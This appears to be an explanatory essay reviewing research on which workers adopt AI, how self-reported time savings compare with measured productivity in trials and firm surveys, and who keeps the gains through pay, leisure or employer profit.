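The task a person is doing is a poor predictor of whether they use AI for it. Bick and colleagues found that differences between tasks explain about 11% of the variation in use. Adding education, race, sex and age raises this to 13%, and accounting for the individual respondent raises it to 44%. Some people use AI for many of their tasks and others for almost none, and demographics explain little of this difference.

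In Denmark, women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. The gap was still 12 points when Humlum and Vestergaard compared coworkers with similar tasks and accounted for age, experience and earnings. Women were about as optimistic as men about how much time ChatGPT could save, though less certain of their estimates. Among workers who expected large time savings but did not plan to use ChatGPT, women more often said they needed training, while men more often mentioned employers' restrictions or confidential data.

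The gap in AI use between men and women also appears outside Denmark. In *From Exposure to Adoption*, Henseke (2026) used face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries in 2024 and found that the gap was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI. AI has the most to offer in those jobs, so women in them who don't use it may be missing out on larger benefits.

Younger workers use AI more. In Denmark, the share of workers using ChatGPT was about 7 percentage points lower for every ten years of age, and a further 6 points lower for every ten years of experience in the occupation. This may be because beginners have more to gain. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that novices tend to benefit most from AI in simple tasks, although the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. But among Danish workers of similar age and experience, those who used ChatGPT were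 already earning slightly more than their colleagues before it arrived.

Henseke also found that exposure to AI predicted adoption more strongly for graduates, for people whose jobs involve abstract work such as analysis and problem-solving, and for employees with a say in decisions at their workplace. In a job with few suitable tasks, a graduate and a school-leaver may both ignore AI, but in a highly exposed job the graduate is much more likely to use it. Workplace size made no difference to the link between exposure and adoption.

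Researchers disagree about how much employers matter. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that adoption in the United States and Europe is closely linked to how firms manage staff and whether they encourage AI use. Henseke puts more weight on workers' skills, the content of their jobs and their influence at work.

A German survey helps reconcile these views. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2024 responses from nearly 10,000 employees in the survey that Lindenlaub and colleagues also used. The survey defined AI broadly, including speech recognition and some robots. Around 64% of employees used AI at least occasionally, but only about a third of these users said their employer had introduced their main tool, while most had found it themselves.

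People used AI more often when their employer had introduced it. Among users whose employer had introduced their main AI tool, 45% worked with AI often or always, compared with 23% of those who had found their own. The first group also received more training and reported larger gains in productivity, but more of them had AI supervising their work. Arntz and colleagues compared people in the same occupation and industry, which rules out some other explanations, but employers may still have introduced AI first in the teams where it was most useful.

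Practice with AI on one kind of work, such as learning to write a good prompt, may also make AI easier to use on another, which would lower a worker's personal cost ξᵢ. Bick and colleagues tested this in three ways.

The first comparison was between people who had already been using AI six months earlier and newer users in the same occupation. The experienced users relied on it for 0.4 more tasks, a modest difference given that workers do 4.7 tasks on average. But enthusiasts tend to start early, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of practice from that of enthusiasm.

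The second test, meant to avoid this problem, compares workers who share one task but happen to differ in their others. For example, two office workers might both schedule meetings, but one also prepares research reports, a task for which many people use AI, while the other sorts deliveries. If the first is more likely to use AI for scheduling too, the habit has probably spread from the reports. From such comparisons, Bick and colleagues estimate that a 10-point rise in AI use across a worker's other tasks makes her 5.4 to 7.0 points more likely to use it for a given task.

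The third test applies the same reasoning to AI use at home. People whose job tasks led them to use AI became roughly 50 percentage points more likely to use it at home, though the margin of error is wide.

Both of the later tests assume that workers who are keen on AI are no more likely than others to get the tasks that suit it, but a manager may well give the research reports to whoever is best with computers. Bick and colleagues compare people within broad occupational groups. A stricter comparison, within detailed job titles, leaves too little variation to study because people with the same title have such similar tasks. The three results agree, which makes learning a plausible explanation, but none of them proves it.

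### Whether better AI will narrow the gap

More capable models raise the gain from using AI, and so far this has favored the people who already use it most. Suppose the gain in the invented jobs doubled from 30% to 60% and nothing else changed. The analysts' overall gain would rise from 10.8% to 21.6%, and the care workers' from 0.6% to 1.2%. The analysts would still gain eighteen times as much as the care workers, but their lead would grow from about 10 percentage points to about 20.

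The gap could widen further as people learn, since those who use AI for one task find it easier to add another. *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, by the Substack writer aleximas, reviews studies of adoption and finds that it often goes with existing advantages, such as higher income. Outside the laboratory, people choose whether to use AI, and those with the judgment to use it well may benefit more. Experiments that give everyone the same tool and training can hide such differences and make AI look like an equalizer.

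AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision, may add to this advantage at first, because somebody has to set them up. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) studies this through agent configuration files on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It argues that building AI into a workflow shows a decision to delegate, whereas a record of use doesn't prove that a worker relies on AI. Programmers are best placed to build agents into their workflows today, and they were already near the top of the adoption rankings.

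There is also good reason to expect the gap in adoption to narrow somewhat. As the gain from AI rises, it will outweigh the drawbacks for some people who had decided against using it, and jobs with low adoption have more of these people. With adoption at 20% among clerks and 60% among analysts, only the clerks' rate has room to double or triple. If the drawbacks only slightly outweigh the present gain for many clerks, even a small improvement in AI could lead many of them to adopt it at once.

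Barriers to using AI can also fall. Bick and colleagues expect more use in confidential work if developers offer systems that protect private data and keep auditable records. They also think training and encouragement would help most where the potential gain is high but workers are reluctant, and they name clerical work as a natural candidate. A receptionist might need no prompting skills to use an agent built into their existing booking software.

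AI can also lower the skill that a task requires. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) distinguish this simplification from speeding a task up and from automating it completely. Their labor market model predicts that AI will reduce wage inequality as simplified tasks open up to more workers.

The American time-savings data fit parts of both accounts, since office staff have been catching up with computer workers in relative terms but not in hours. The same pattern can appear in the invented jobs. If the gain doubles to 60% while adoption rises to 80% among analysts, 60% among clerks and 40% among care workers, the overall gains become 28.8%, 18% and 2.4%. Analysts then gain 1.6 times as much as clerks, down from 3.6 times, but their lead grows from 7.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

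The care workers remain far behind because only a tenth of their work suits AI. That share could shrink if AI speeds up their paperwork and they spend the saved time with patients. Other kinds of AI may be useful in some hands-on jobs. *Who Delegates to AI?* points out that exposure scores based on language models overlook occupations such as gas plant operators and railroad conductors, who control machinery. But a better chatbot is unlikely to help an animal caretaker much, so the gap between desk jobs may well narrow while hands-on workers fall further behind.

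## Whether workers' reports match measured productivity

Most of the evidence that AI saves time comes from workers who estimated how long the same work would have taken without it. They did not do the work both ways, so their estimates can be wrong. Overestimates may lead people to support AI because of a gain they never had, while underestimates may lead them to dismiss a tool that helps them. Researchers can check the reports against experiments, which compare work done with and without AI, and against the results of companies whose employees report being more productive.

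### Experiments in different occupations

In a randomized controlled trial, researchers assign access to AI at random, by person or by task, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Most trials have found productivity gains, and *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) lists examples in writing, legal analysis, consulting and programming.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study from a real workplace, found that an AI assistant made customer support agents at a large software firm much more productive. Novices gained most, presumably because a suggested reply helps more when an agent does not yet know the answer. The study measured productivity from data on the agents' work, so the result does not depend on what they believed. In Kemp's Gallup survey, by contrast, AI users in service and office support jobs were more likely than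 others to report little or no effect. The two studies covered different workers, but it remains possible that some people gain more than they notice.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues caution that when a task is simple, part of novices' gain may come from "passive pasting", or handing in the AI's output unchanged. The work gets done faster, but the novice may learn little from it.

A 2023 experiment by Peng and colleagues found a 56% speedup for programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that the task was to write a very basic web server, which AI models have probably seen many times in training. Field studies of programmers doing real work find increases of 14–51% in measures like lines of code or the number of changes submitted. But AI can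 raise those counts without anyone getting more done, by writing longer code or leading people to split one change into several.

Surveys have tended to show larger gains than experiments, and part of the difference may also be that the surveys cover newer, better AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, notes that most of the relevant experiments other than its own date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later.

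### Developers who felt faster

To check a self-report, researchers need both the person's estimate and a measurement of the same work. METR knows of only one study that collected both, and METR's own researchers, Becker and colleagues, ran it.

Sixteen programmers, each with long experience of a large open-source project, listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models in the first half of 2025.

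Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Jobs actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts' predictions were further off than the developers', with economists expecting a 39% cut and machine learning researchers 38%.

The developers' forecasts for individual jobs had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time the jobs took, so they weren't bad at judging time in general. The measured times were also their own records of how long they spent on each job, which means they knew roughly how long the work had taken. They went wrong mainly in imagining how long it would have taken without AI, which the time-savings surveys also ask people to do.

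Becker and colleagues found several likely reasons for the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The AI also lacked much of the developers' knowledge of their projects, and it slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues think AI could be a great help to someone starting a small project or working in unfamiliar code. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude from other studies that workers gain more when they know the project well, so the effect of familiarity is unsettled.

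Developers now have much better tools, so the slowdown should no longer be taken to describe AI's effect on their work. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original group | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
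| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, but the true speedup is probably larger than these averages. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. METR considers the results only very weak evidence of how much faster developers have become.

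In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed the experiment's data and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on the tasks where developers had expected AI to save the most time. People may therefore have a fair idea of where AI helps them, even if they misjudge how much.

Other evidence from 2026 points to larger gains. METR (2026) examined January transcripts from seven technical staff members using Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and estimated that it made them 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they gave it. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the true gain. Epoch AI asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce changes to the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. By these estimates, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of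 work on a small but growing share of days. Both studies cover work that people chose to do with AI available, so they are stronger evidence that developers have sped up than they are of the size of the gain.

Developers' own estimates have risen too. From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Seven people answered ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may well lean towards enthusiasts.

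### Why estimates go wrong

Workers' expectations probably influence their reports. The developers in the first trial expected a 24% saving and reported 20%, so weeks of slower work barely changed their estimate. In the 2026 survey, METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it, though they may have overcorrected or do different work. If expectations matter this much, they will raise reported gains in occupations where people are excited about AI, such as computing, and lower them where people are suspicious of it.

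Work can also feel faster because it has become easier. Some developers in the first trial said AI made programming take less effort, and most kept using Cursor afterward, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were knowingly trading speed for ease. When easier work feels faster, workers report saving more time, most of all in jobs where AI takes over tiring mental work such as drafting.

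People may overstate how much time AI saves them because they forget the time they spend using it. Screen recordings from the first trial show that developers spent less time writing code and searching for information when they could use AI, but more time writing prompts, waiting for answers (4% of their time) and reviewing and cleaning up the output (9%). They were also idle slightly more often. The error is probably greatest in work that needs careful checking, such as programming, law and medicine, and smaller when there is little to check, as when a waiter asks a chatbot to reword a sign.

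Workers' reports can overstate how much time AI saves a firm when a colleague checks the work. A lawyer can truthfully report that AI saved her two hours on a contract, even if a partner at her firm then spent an extra hour finding the mistakes and the firm saved only one hour overall.

The top bracket in the St. Louis Fed survey is open-ended, so it doesn't show how large the largest time savings are. This probably understates the gain in computing more than in cleaning or food service. The bottom bracket's effect is harder to predict, because it treats five minutes and fifty minutes as the same answer and the error depends on the number researchers assign to it.

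Changes in the quality of work can make workers' reports too low or too high. If a teacher spends as long as usual on a lesson plan but produces a better one, she may report no gain because she saved no time. If a programmer finishes early but leaves more bugs, the gain she reports is too high. Developers in METR's second trial said that the quality of their code and the amount of testing and documentation sometimes depended on whether they could use AI.

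These errors could distort comparisons between occupations as well as the overall average. In the Fed data for late 2025 to mid-2026, computer and mathematical workers reported saving 4.3% of their hours, and production workers reported saving 1.7%. If computer and mathematical workers actually saved half as much as they reported, and production workers reported accurately, the gap would shrink from 2.6 percentage points to less than half a point. The only direct test covers programmers, so there is no evidence that errors differ this much between occupations, or that nurses or clerks make the same mistakes as programmers.

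### Why companies see less than their employees

In organizations that have adopted AI, 65% of employees told Gallup that it had improved their productivity. Yotzov and colleagues found much smaller gains when they surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of the executives said it had had no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29%. In November 2026, Loran's *80% of employees feel more productive from AI* compared that share with the 37% of companies that see a gain in profit. A company can become more productive without becoming more profitable if the gains go toward AI subscriptions or lower prices.

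Workers' and executives' answers conflict less than they seem to. A worker can say yes to Gallup because AI saves her ten minutes a day, which is about 2% of her time. In the Fed survey, the average saving across all workers was 2.2% of hours in mid-2026. Even if every report were accurate and every saved hour went into more work, the typical company would produce only about 2% more. Executives report even smaller gains, and that difference still needs explaining.

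Workers' reports and measured productivity differ partly because AI still takes up a small share of working time. American employees told Yotzov and colleagues that they used it for an average of 1.8 hours a week, and executives used it for about 1.5. The Fed data imply that each hour of use saves around twenty minutes, so 1.8 hours would save about 36 minutes, or 1.5% of a 40-hour week. An executive would struggle to detect a saving that small in sales figures, which also depend on prices, competitors and the wider economy.

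The same arithmetic applies within a job. Writing code is only 25–35% of the work of developing software, according to Dubach (2026). If AI doubled the speed of coding and changed nothing else, a team's total output would rise by about 14–21%. A programmer who spends most of her day coding could notice the doubled speed even though her team's output rose much less.

A second explanation is that companies have given people AI without changing how the work is organized. Only about one in ten employees in organizations that have adopted AI strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done there. Executives interviewed in *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) said in November 2026 that most companies had not worked out what to do once their staff had the tools. When one person works faster, work can then pile up for the next person. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data from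 the software analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but the time spent reviewing their code, the bugs per developer and the incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output.

This is good evidence of a bottleneck in software, where computers log every step. It is weaker evidence for other industries. It also does not prove that reorganizing the work would produce the missing gains, because some of the extra bugs may come from the AI-written code itself and would remain under any workflow.

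Gains may also take time to reach the accounts. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American financial executives at the end of 2025. They asked how much AI had raised output per worker that year, and the average answer was 1.8%. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and the number of employees, from which they calculated a second figure:

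implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

Executives reported a productivity gain of 1.8% for 2025, but changes in revenue and staffing implied a gain of only 0.6%. The changes they expected for 2026 implied a gain of 1.8%. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that better work may take about a year to show up in sales. They compare this delay with the spread of computers, which the economist Robert Solow said in 1987 could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth picked up in the 1990s.

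The evidence for a lag is a forecast, though, from people who had also reported the larger gain. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' American and British surveys expect a 1.4% productivity gain over the next three years. Yotzov and colleagues show that these executives have predicted their own firms' sales and hiring quite well in the past, so their forecast is worth taking seriously. But AI's effects may be harder to predict than ordinary sales. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that management's optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity.

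Reported gains also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Yotzov and colleagues asked American executives about the volume of sales per employee and found an average gain of under 0.3% over three years. Baslandze and colleagues asked about output per worker at almost the same time and found a gain of 1.8% in a single year. An executive whose staff answer customers faster may count that as output even though sales have not changed. Baslandze and colleagues also calculated a gain from revenue and staffing, and got 0.6%, which is much closer to the first survey's result. This figure also relies on executives' judgment of how much AI changed revenue and staffing, so it is not a measurement.

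Answer brackets also affect the results of these surveys. Yotzov and colleagues counted any reported gain below 5% as 2.5%, so a firm that gained half a percent would count as either 2.5% or zero, depending on which answer the executive chose. Baslandze and colleagues recalculated their results using the top and bottom of each bracket, and the gap between the reported and implied gains remained.

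Yotzov and colleagues asked about 3,000 American employees the same questions as the executives. The employees were more positive about AI's effect so far on their employer's sales per worker, so differences in wording cannot be the full explanation. The employees may have generalized from their own experience, since few of them see the company's accounts.

The best supported of these explanations is that workers use AI for only a small share of their working time, which explains why no survey of the average company shows a large effect. The other explanations help account for the remaining difference between a gain of around 2% and one of 0.3% or 0.6%, but the present data are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

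Executives agree with workers about where the gains are largest. Among British firms, Yotzov and colleagues found average productivity gains of 0.8% in information and communications and 0.5% in professional and scientific services, both above the average for all firms. In the American survey, the implied gain was about 0.8% in finance and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. Executives may share their staff's assumptions about which jobs suit AI, but their answers still give some support to the ranking of occupations in workers' reports, if not to the size of the savings.

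### What a reported saving is worth

An accurate report of time saved can still overstate the value of AI, because people change what they do once a task takes less time. METR (2026) illustrates this with a software engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and code changes. Without AI, each document or code change takes her an hour. AI doubles her speed on code changes and has no effect on documents. She still splits her time equally, so she produces four documents and eight code changes a day, compared with four of each before.

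Her old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a productivity gain of 33%. Her new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value normally lies between the two, because the extra code changes were not worth an hour each to her before AI. If, for example, the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises 41%, from 4 to about 5.7.

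The Fed survey's question is about the new work, so it corresponds to the 50% figure, the highest of the three. The differences between the three figures grow as AI improves. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67% on the old work, 124% in value and 200% on the new work. Reported time savings may therefore become a worse guide to value in occupations where AI advances fastest.

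"Cadillac task" is METR's term for a task that people take on only because AI has made it quick. Suppose a receptionist uses AI to make an illustrated waiting-room newsletter in one hour instead of six. She has saved five hours by the survey's definition, but she would never have spent six hours on a newsletter, and it may have little value to the clinic.

The same problem affects estimates that do not rely on workers' memories. Anthropic's Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated from chats with Claude that the chatbot could raise productivity across the economy by about 17%. They based this on it cutting the time for the tasks in those chats by 80%. METR thinks the estimate is probably too high, since people tend to bring a chatbot the tasks it can speed up most.

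METR orders the three figures on the assumption that people know how much AI speeds up each task and choose their work accordingly. The first trial gives reason to doubt that. Someone who wrongly believes AI makes her faster may spend more time on work where it slows her down, so her output could fall while her reported savings rise.

Measures of time and output also miss some of what workers value. The median respondent in METR's 2026 survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because nobody had to pay and much of what the tools produce goes to employers. But a worker may be willing to pay for an easier day even if she works no faster and produces no more than before.

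## Who keeps the gains, and why a useful tool can feel like a threat

Suppose a freelance translator charges €40 an hour and AI cuts a ten-hour job to six hours. If her client still pays €400, she keeps the gain, either as four free hours or as time for another job. If the client pays only for the hours she works, she earns €240 and the client keeps the gain. She saves four hours either way, but in the second case she will probably think of them as lost work. The company that sells her the AI also takes a share through its subscription fee.

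Employees can rarely bargain over each task like this. When a worker gets faster, her employer may let her work less hard, give her more interesting work, raise her pay, assign her more of the same work, or employ fewer people. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), the outcome depends on factors such as competition between firms, demand for labor, collective bargaining and how much say workers have over the technology. Firms with little competition can keep the gain as profit instead of cutting prices. Even if prices fall, customers are less likely to notice AI's role than people who lose their jobs to it.

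### Time that workers keep

In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Bank of Korea economists Suh and Oh traced where saved time goes. They surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. They asked AI users how their weekly hours on each of their main tasks had changed, and how much they now produced, with their output before AI set at 100.

People who had used AI in the previous week saved an average of 3.8% of their working time, or 1.4% averaged across all workers. About half of the AI users saved little or no time. Time saved had almost no correlation with change in output (0.008), so workers who saved a lot of time were no more likely to have increased their output than those who saved none. This was also true among people in the same occupation and industry.

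Suh and Oh conclude that workers take the gain mainly as leisure on the job. A salaried worker with a fixed amount to do gets nothing extra for doing more, so she may as well slow down. But Suh and Oh's figures suggest that leisure accounts for only part of the gain. The share of time at work that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week, whereas a 3.8% saving is about an hour and a half. The near-zero correlation doesn't show where the other hour went, because people had to guess both numbers, and random errors in their guesses would pull the correlation toward zero even if some of the saved time became output.

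Workers seem to value the time AI saves them more than the extra output. Suh and Oh asked users how AI had changed their job satisfaction, on a scale from −5 to 5. Users who saved an additional 10% of their working time rated the change 0.39 points higher, while those who produced an additional 10% rated it only 0.07 points higher. Both effects are small, but the difference makes sense if employers get most of the benefit from extra output.

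AI can also change what kind of work fills the day. In Suh and Oh's model, part of a worker's well-being comes from fulfilling work:

fulfillment = Σ mᵢ × hᵢ

Here hᵢ is the number of hours she spends on task *i*, and mᵢ is how meaningful she finds it. Suppose an illustrator spends 20 hours a week drawing, which she rates at 0.9, and 20 hours on emails and invoices, rated at 0.2. Her total is 22. If AI saves her ten hours of paperwork and she draws instead, the total rises to 29. If it saves her ten hours of drawing and she spends them writing to clients, the total falls to 15. A survey of time savings would record ten hours in both cases. Among the Korean workers, the share of time spent on fulfilling tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others, and relatively few people clearly gained in both time and mix of tasks.

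### How little reaches pay

Workers are more likely to notice a pay rise than a slightly easier day. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) examined whether AI had raised pay in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, covering the same eleven exposed occupations as their earlier survey, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their time on average, but neither their earnings nor their recorded hours had changed measurably.

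*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) revises the analysis and reaches the same conclusion with a wider margin of error. It rules out average effects on earnings larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch, whereas the 2025 version ruled out effects larger than 1%.

Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to, but this gap existed before ChatGPT was released. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared growth in pay rather than levels of pay. If users' pay rises from 110 to 121 and non-users' pay from 100 to 110, both have grown by 10% and the chatbot has added nothing to users' pay.

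The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day. It also held where employers encouraged AI, bought a company chatbot and trained staff to use it. Estimates for single occupations are rougher, but there was no significant effect in any of them, including software development and marketing, where people often negotiate their own pay, and teaching, where unions bargain for everyone. In line with the records, 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

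If employers had passed on the whole 3% as higher pay, the increase would have appeared in the records, but an increase a third that size could have gone undetected. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some workers may accept unchanged pay because AI makes their work easier or more engaging. Others may overestimate how much time they save, which would mean there is less to share.

About 85% of Danish users said they moved the saved time to other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or time off. The Danish and Korean surveys measured leisure differently, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Danish users reported directly what they did with the time, and some may not have wanted to admit to resting. Suh and Oh calculated leisure from the hours people reported. Even when workers move saved time to other tasks, they may not count the result as more output.

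Some of that time goes to work that AI created. Between 8% and 18% of Danish users, depending on how much their employer supported AI, had taken on new tasks because of it, such as checking what a chatbot had written. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% said AI had added to their workload, mostly because they had to watch for and respond to students' use of it.

Between November 2022 and December 2024, the earnings of chatbot users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Humlum and Vestergaard think chatbots may help newcomers by supplying expertise they lack. But people often change occupation for better pay, with or without AI, and this figure does not compare users with other people who switched. AI may therefore explain only part of the difference. There were also too few switchers to raise users' average pay.

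The Danish records end in December 2024, before most of today's AI agents existed, so they can't show what happens when the gains are larger. An experiment with German employers gives some idea of what firms intend. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) surveyed tax advisers and showed a random selection of them expert estimates of how much of the profession's work computers could do. The estimate for tax clerks was 100% of core tasks. Advisers who saw the estimates expected higher revenue and profit than those who did not, but almost no additional wage growth.

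Clients would not get lower prices either, because a fee schedule largely fixes what German tax advisers charge. The extra profit would come from clerks serving more clients in the same time. Clerks have been in short supply for years, which should have given them more bargaining power over pay. Expectations in one profession are limited evidence, but they fit the Danish pay records well. A tax clerk in such a firm could find AI very useful and still see the benefit go to her employer.

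### What Claude users report

In *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Anthropic studied how users of its chatbot, Claude, see these gains. An AI interviewer asked 80,508 of them open-ended questions in December 2025. Claude then sorted the answers and rated how much more productive each person seemed to have become, from 1 (less productive) to 7. The average was 5.1, although 42% of respondents gave no clear indication.

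People in the best-paid occupations reported the largest gains, but some of the lowest-paid workers reported large ones too. The low-paid workers' gains are surprising because cleaners and food-service workers save little time in the Fed data. The examples suggest that AI helped these workers with their own projects, even if it did little for their jobs. One delivery driver was using Claude to start an online business, and a landscaper was building a music app. Workers don't depend on an employer to pass on the gains from projects like these.

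In about a quarter of the interviews, people indicated who benefited from the extra productivity. Most named themselves, while 10% said employers or clients were asking for and getting more work. A smaller share mentioned AI companies. Senior professionals were more likely to say they benefited personally (80%) than early-career workers (60%). Senior people usually have more control over their time, so they may find it easier to keep the time they save. One software developer said project managers had started assigning harder bugs after AI arrived.

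The gap between 60% and 80% is based on far fewer than 81,000 people. Anthropic could infer career stage for only about half of the respondents. If that half named a beneficiary as often as the rest did, the comparison covers about 10,000 people. An early-career worker who didn't name herself as a beneficiary may still have benefited, since nobody asked her directly.

The sample and the method have other weaknesses. All the respondents had personal Claude accounts and chose to take part, and Anthropic acknowledges that such people may be more likely to see the benefits as their own. Claude inferred their occupations, career stages and worries from passing remarks, and some of its guesses will be wrong. Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding that its product helps people, although it also published the less flattering results.

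A fifth of respondents worried about AI displacing workers, and people in the most exposed quarter of jobs mentioned a threat to their own role three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. Anthropic also compared this worry with how much AI had changed people's speed. People whom AI had slowed down were often worried, and among everyone else, worry rose steadily with the size of the speedup.

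A large speedup can be alarming because it shows a worker how few people her employer might need. If ten analysts each become twice as fast and the amount of work stays the same, five of them can do it all. All ten keep their jobs only if demand for their analyses doubles. An analyst can see how much faster she has become, but she can't know whether demand will keep up.

### Why hope and fear can rise together

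Anthropic's next survey, reported in June 2026, seems to point in the opposite direction. Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 users to a sample of their Claude sessions, and measured how much each person delegated by the share of sessions in which Claude did a task with little input from them. The people who delegated most were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their work over the next year. This held for pay, job security, the ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and human contact. The differences were largest for pay and finding a job.

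Only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year. They worried more about others, especially junior colleagues, and more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job above 60%. Fears for everyone's jobs were greater in lower-income countries.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. The interviews compared how much faster people worked with how much they feared AI, while the later survey compared how much they delegated to AI with how hopeful they were about it. Someone who hands whole tasks to Claude may not be much faster overall, and someone who expects AI to raise her pay may also think she could lose her job to it.

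Heavy users may have stronger feelings in both directions. In a hypothetical survey, 10 of 100 light users are hopeful about their jobs, 10 are afraid and 80 expect little change, while 40 of 100 heavy users are hopeful, 25 are afraid and 35 expect little change. A researcher could report that heavy users are more optimistic or that they are more afraid, depending on which feeling the researcher counts.

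CNBC and SurveyMonkey (2026) found something similar when they asked American workers how AI had affected their sense of job security.

| How often people use AI at work | Feel more secure | Feel less secure |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 27% | 22% |
| Weekly | 10% | 25% |
| Once a month or less | 3% | 24% |
| Never | 4% | 10% |

Daily users were almost seven times as likely as people who never use AI to say it made them feel more secure, but also twice as likely to say it made them feel less secure. Among AI users, however, the share who felt less secure barely changed with how often they used it. More frequent use therefore does not seem to bring more fear, whereas a larger speedup did in Anthropic's interviews.

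The U-shape may not be reliable. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* describes a hump instead, with concern about job loss highest among workers who neither agreed nor disagreed that AI had made them more productive. The Boston Fed asked about productivity in general, while Anthropic's U-shape concerns speed and is based on scores Claude gave to open-ended answers. Until someone asks a representative sample the same structured questions, it is safer to conclude only that finding AI useful doesn't reliably remove the fear of losing work to it.

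Who keeps the gains may explain some of the remaining difference. Managers made up 23% of the June sample, about three times their share of American employment, and most of the managers interviewed for Anthropic's earlier study were entrepreneurs. An entrepreneur who delegates a task to AI keeps the time or money it saves, whereas an employee who does so shows her boss that she is no longer needed for that task. This explanation would fit the difference between senior and early-career workers, but neither study tested it.

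It may also be that delegation does not make people optimistic and enthusiasts simply delegate more. Anthropic tried to check this by controlling for how long people had used Claude, and the results hardly changed. But length of use is a weak measure of enthusiasm, since people can sign up early out of worry. The sample was also unusual. Around 30% of respondents worked in computing, compared with 4% of American workers, only 12% were women, and Anthropic excluded people who rarely used Claude. However, Anthropic asked people directly about their expectations, so these results depend less on an AI's interpretation than the interview results do.

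### People who face AI's competition

AI can threaten people who get no use from it. Some of the artists and writers in Anthropic's interviews found AI too rigid to help with their own work, yet feared that its spread would make work harder to find. They could be right on both counts, because a client may be happy with a picture that falls below an artist's own standards. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a tool that makes clients more productive can reduce the income of the people who used to supply them.

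*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models how AI affects wages. Workers whose jobs AI can do compete with it, so its price limits what they can earn, and their wages fall as AI gets cheaper. Workers whom the AI sector needs earn more as AI becomes more productive. In the model, neither effect depends on how many people AI has displaced.

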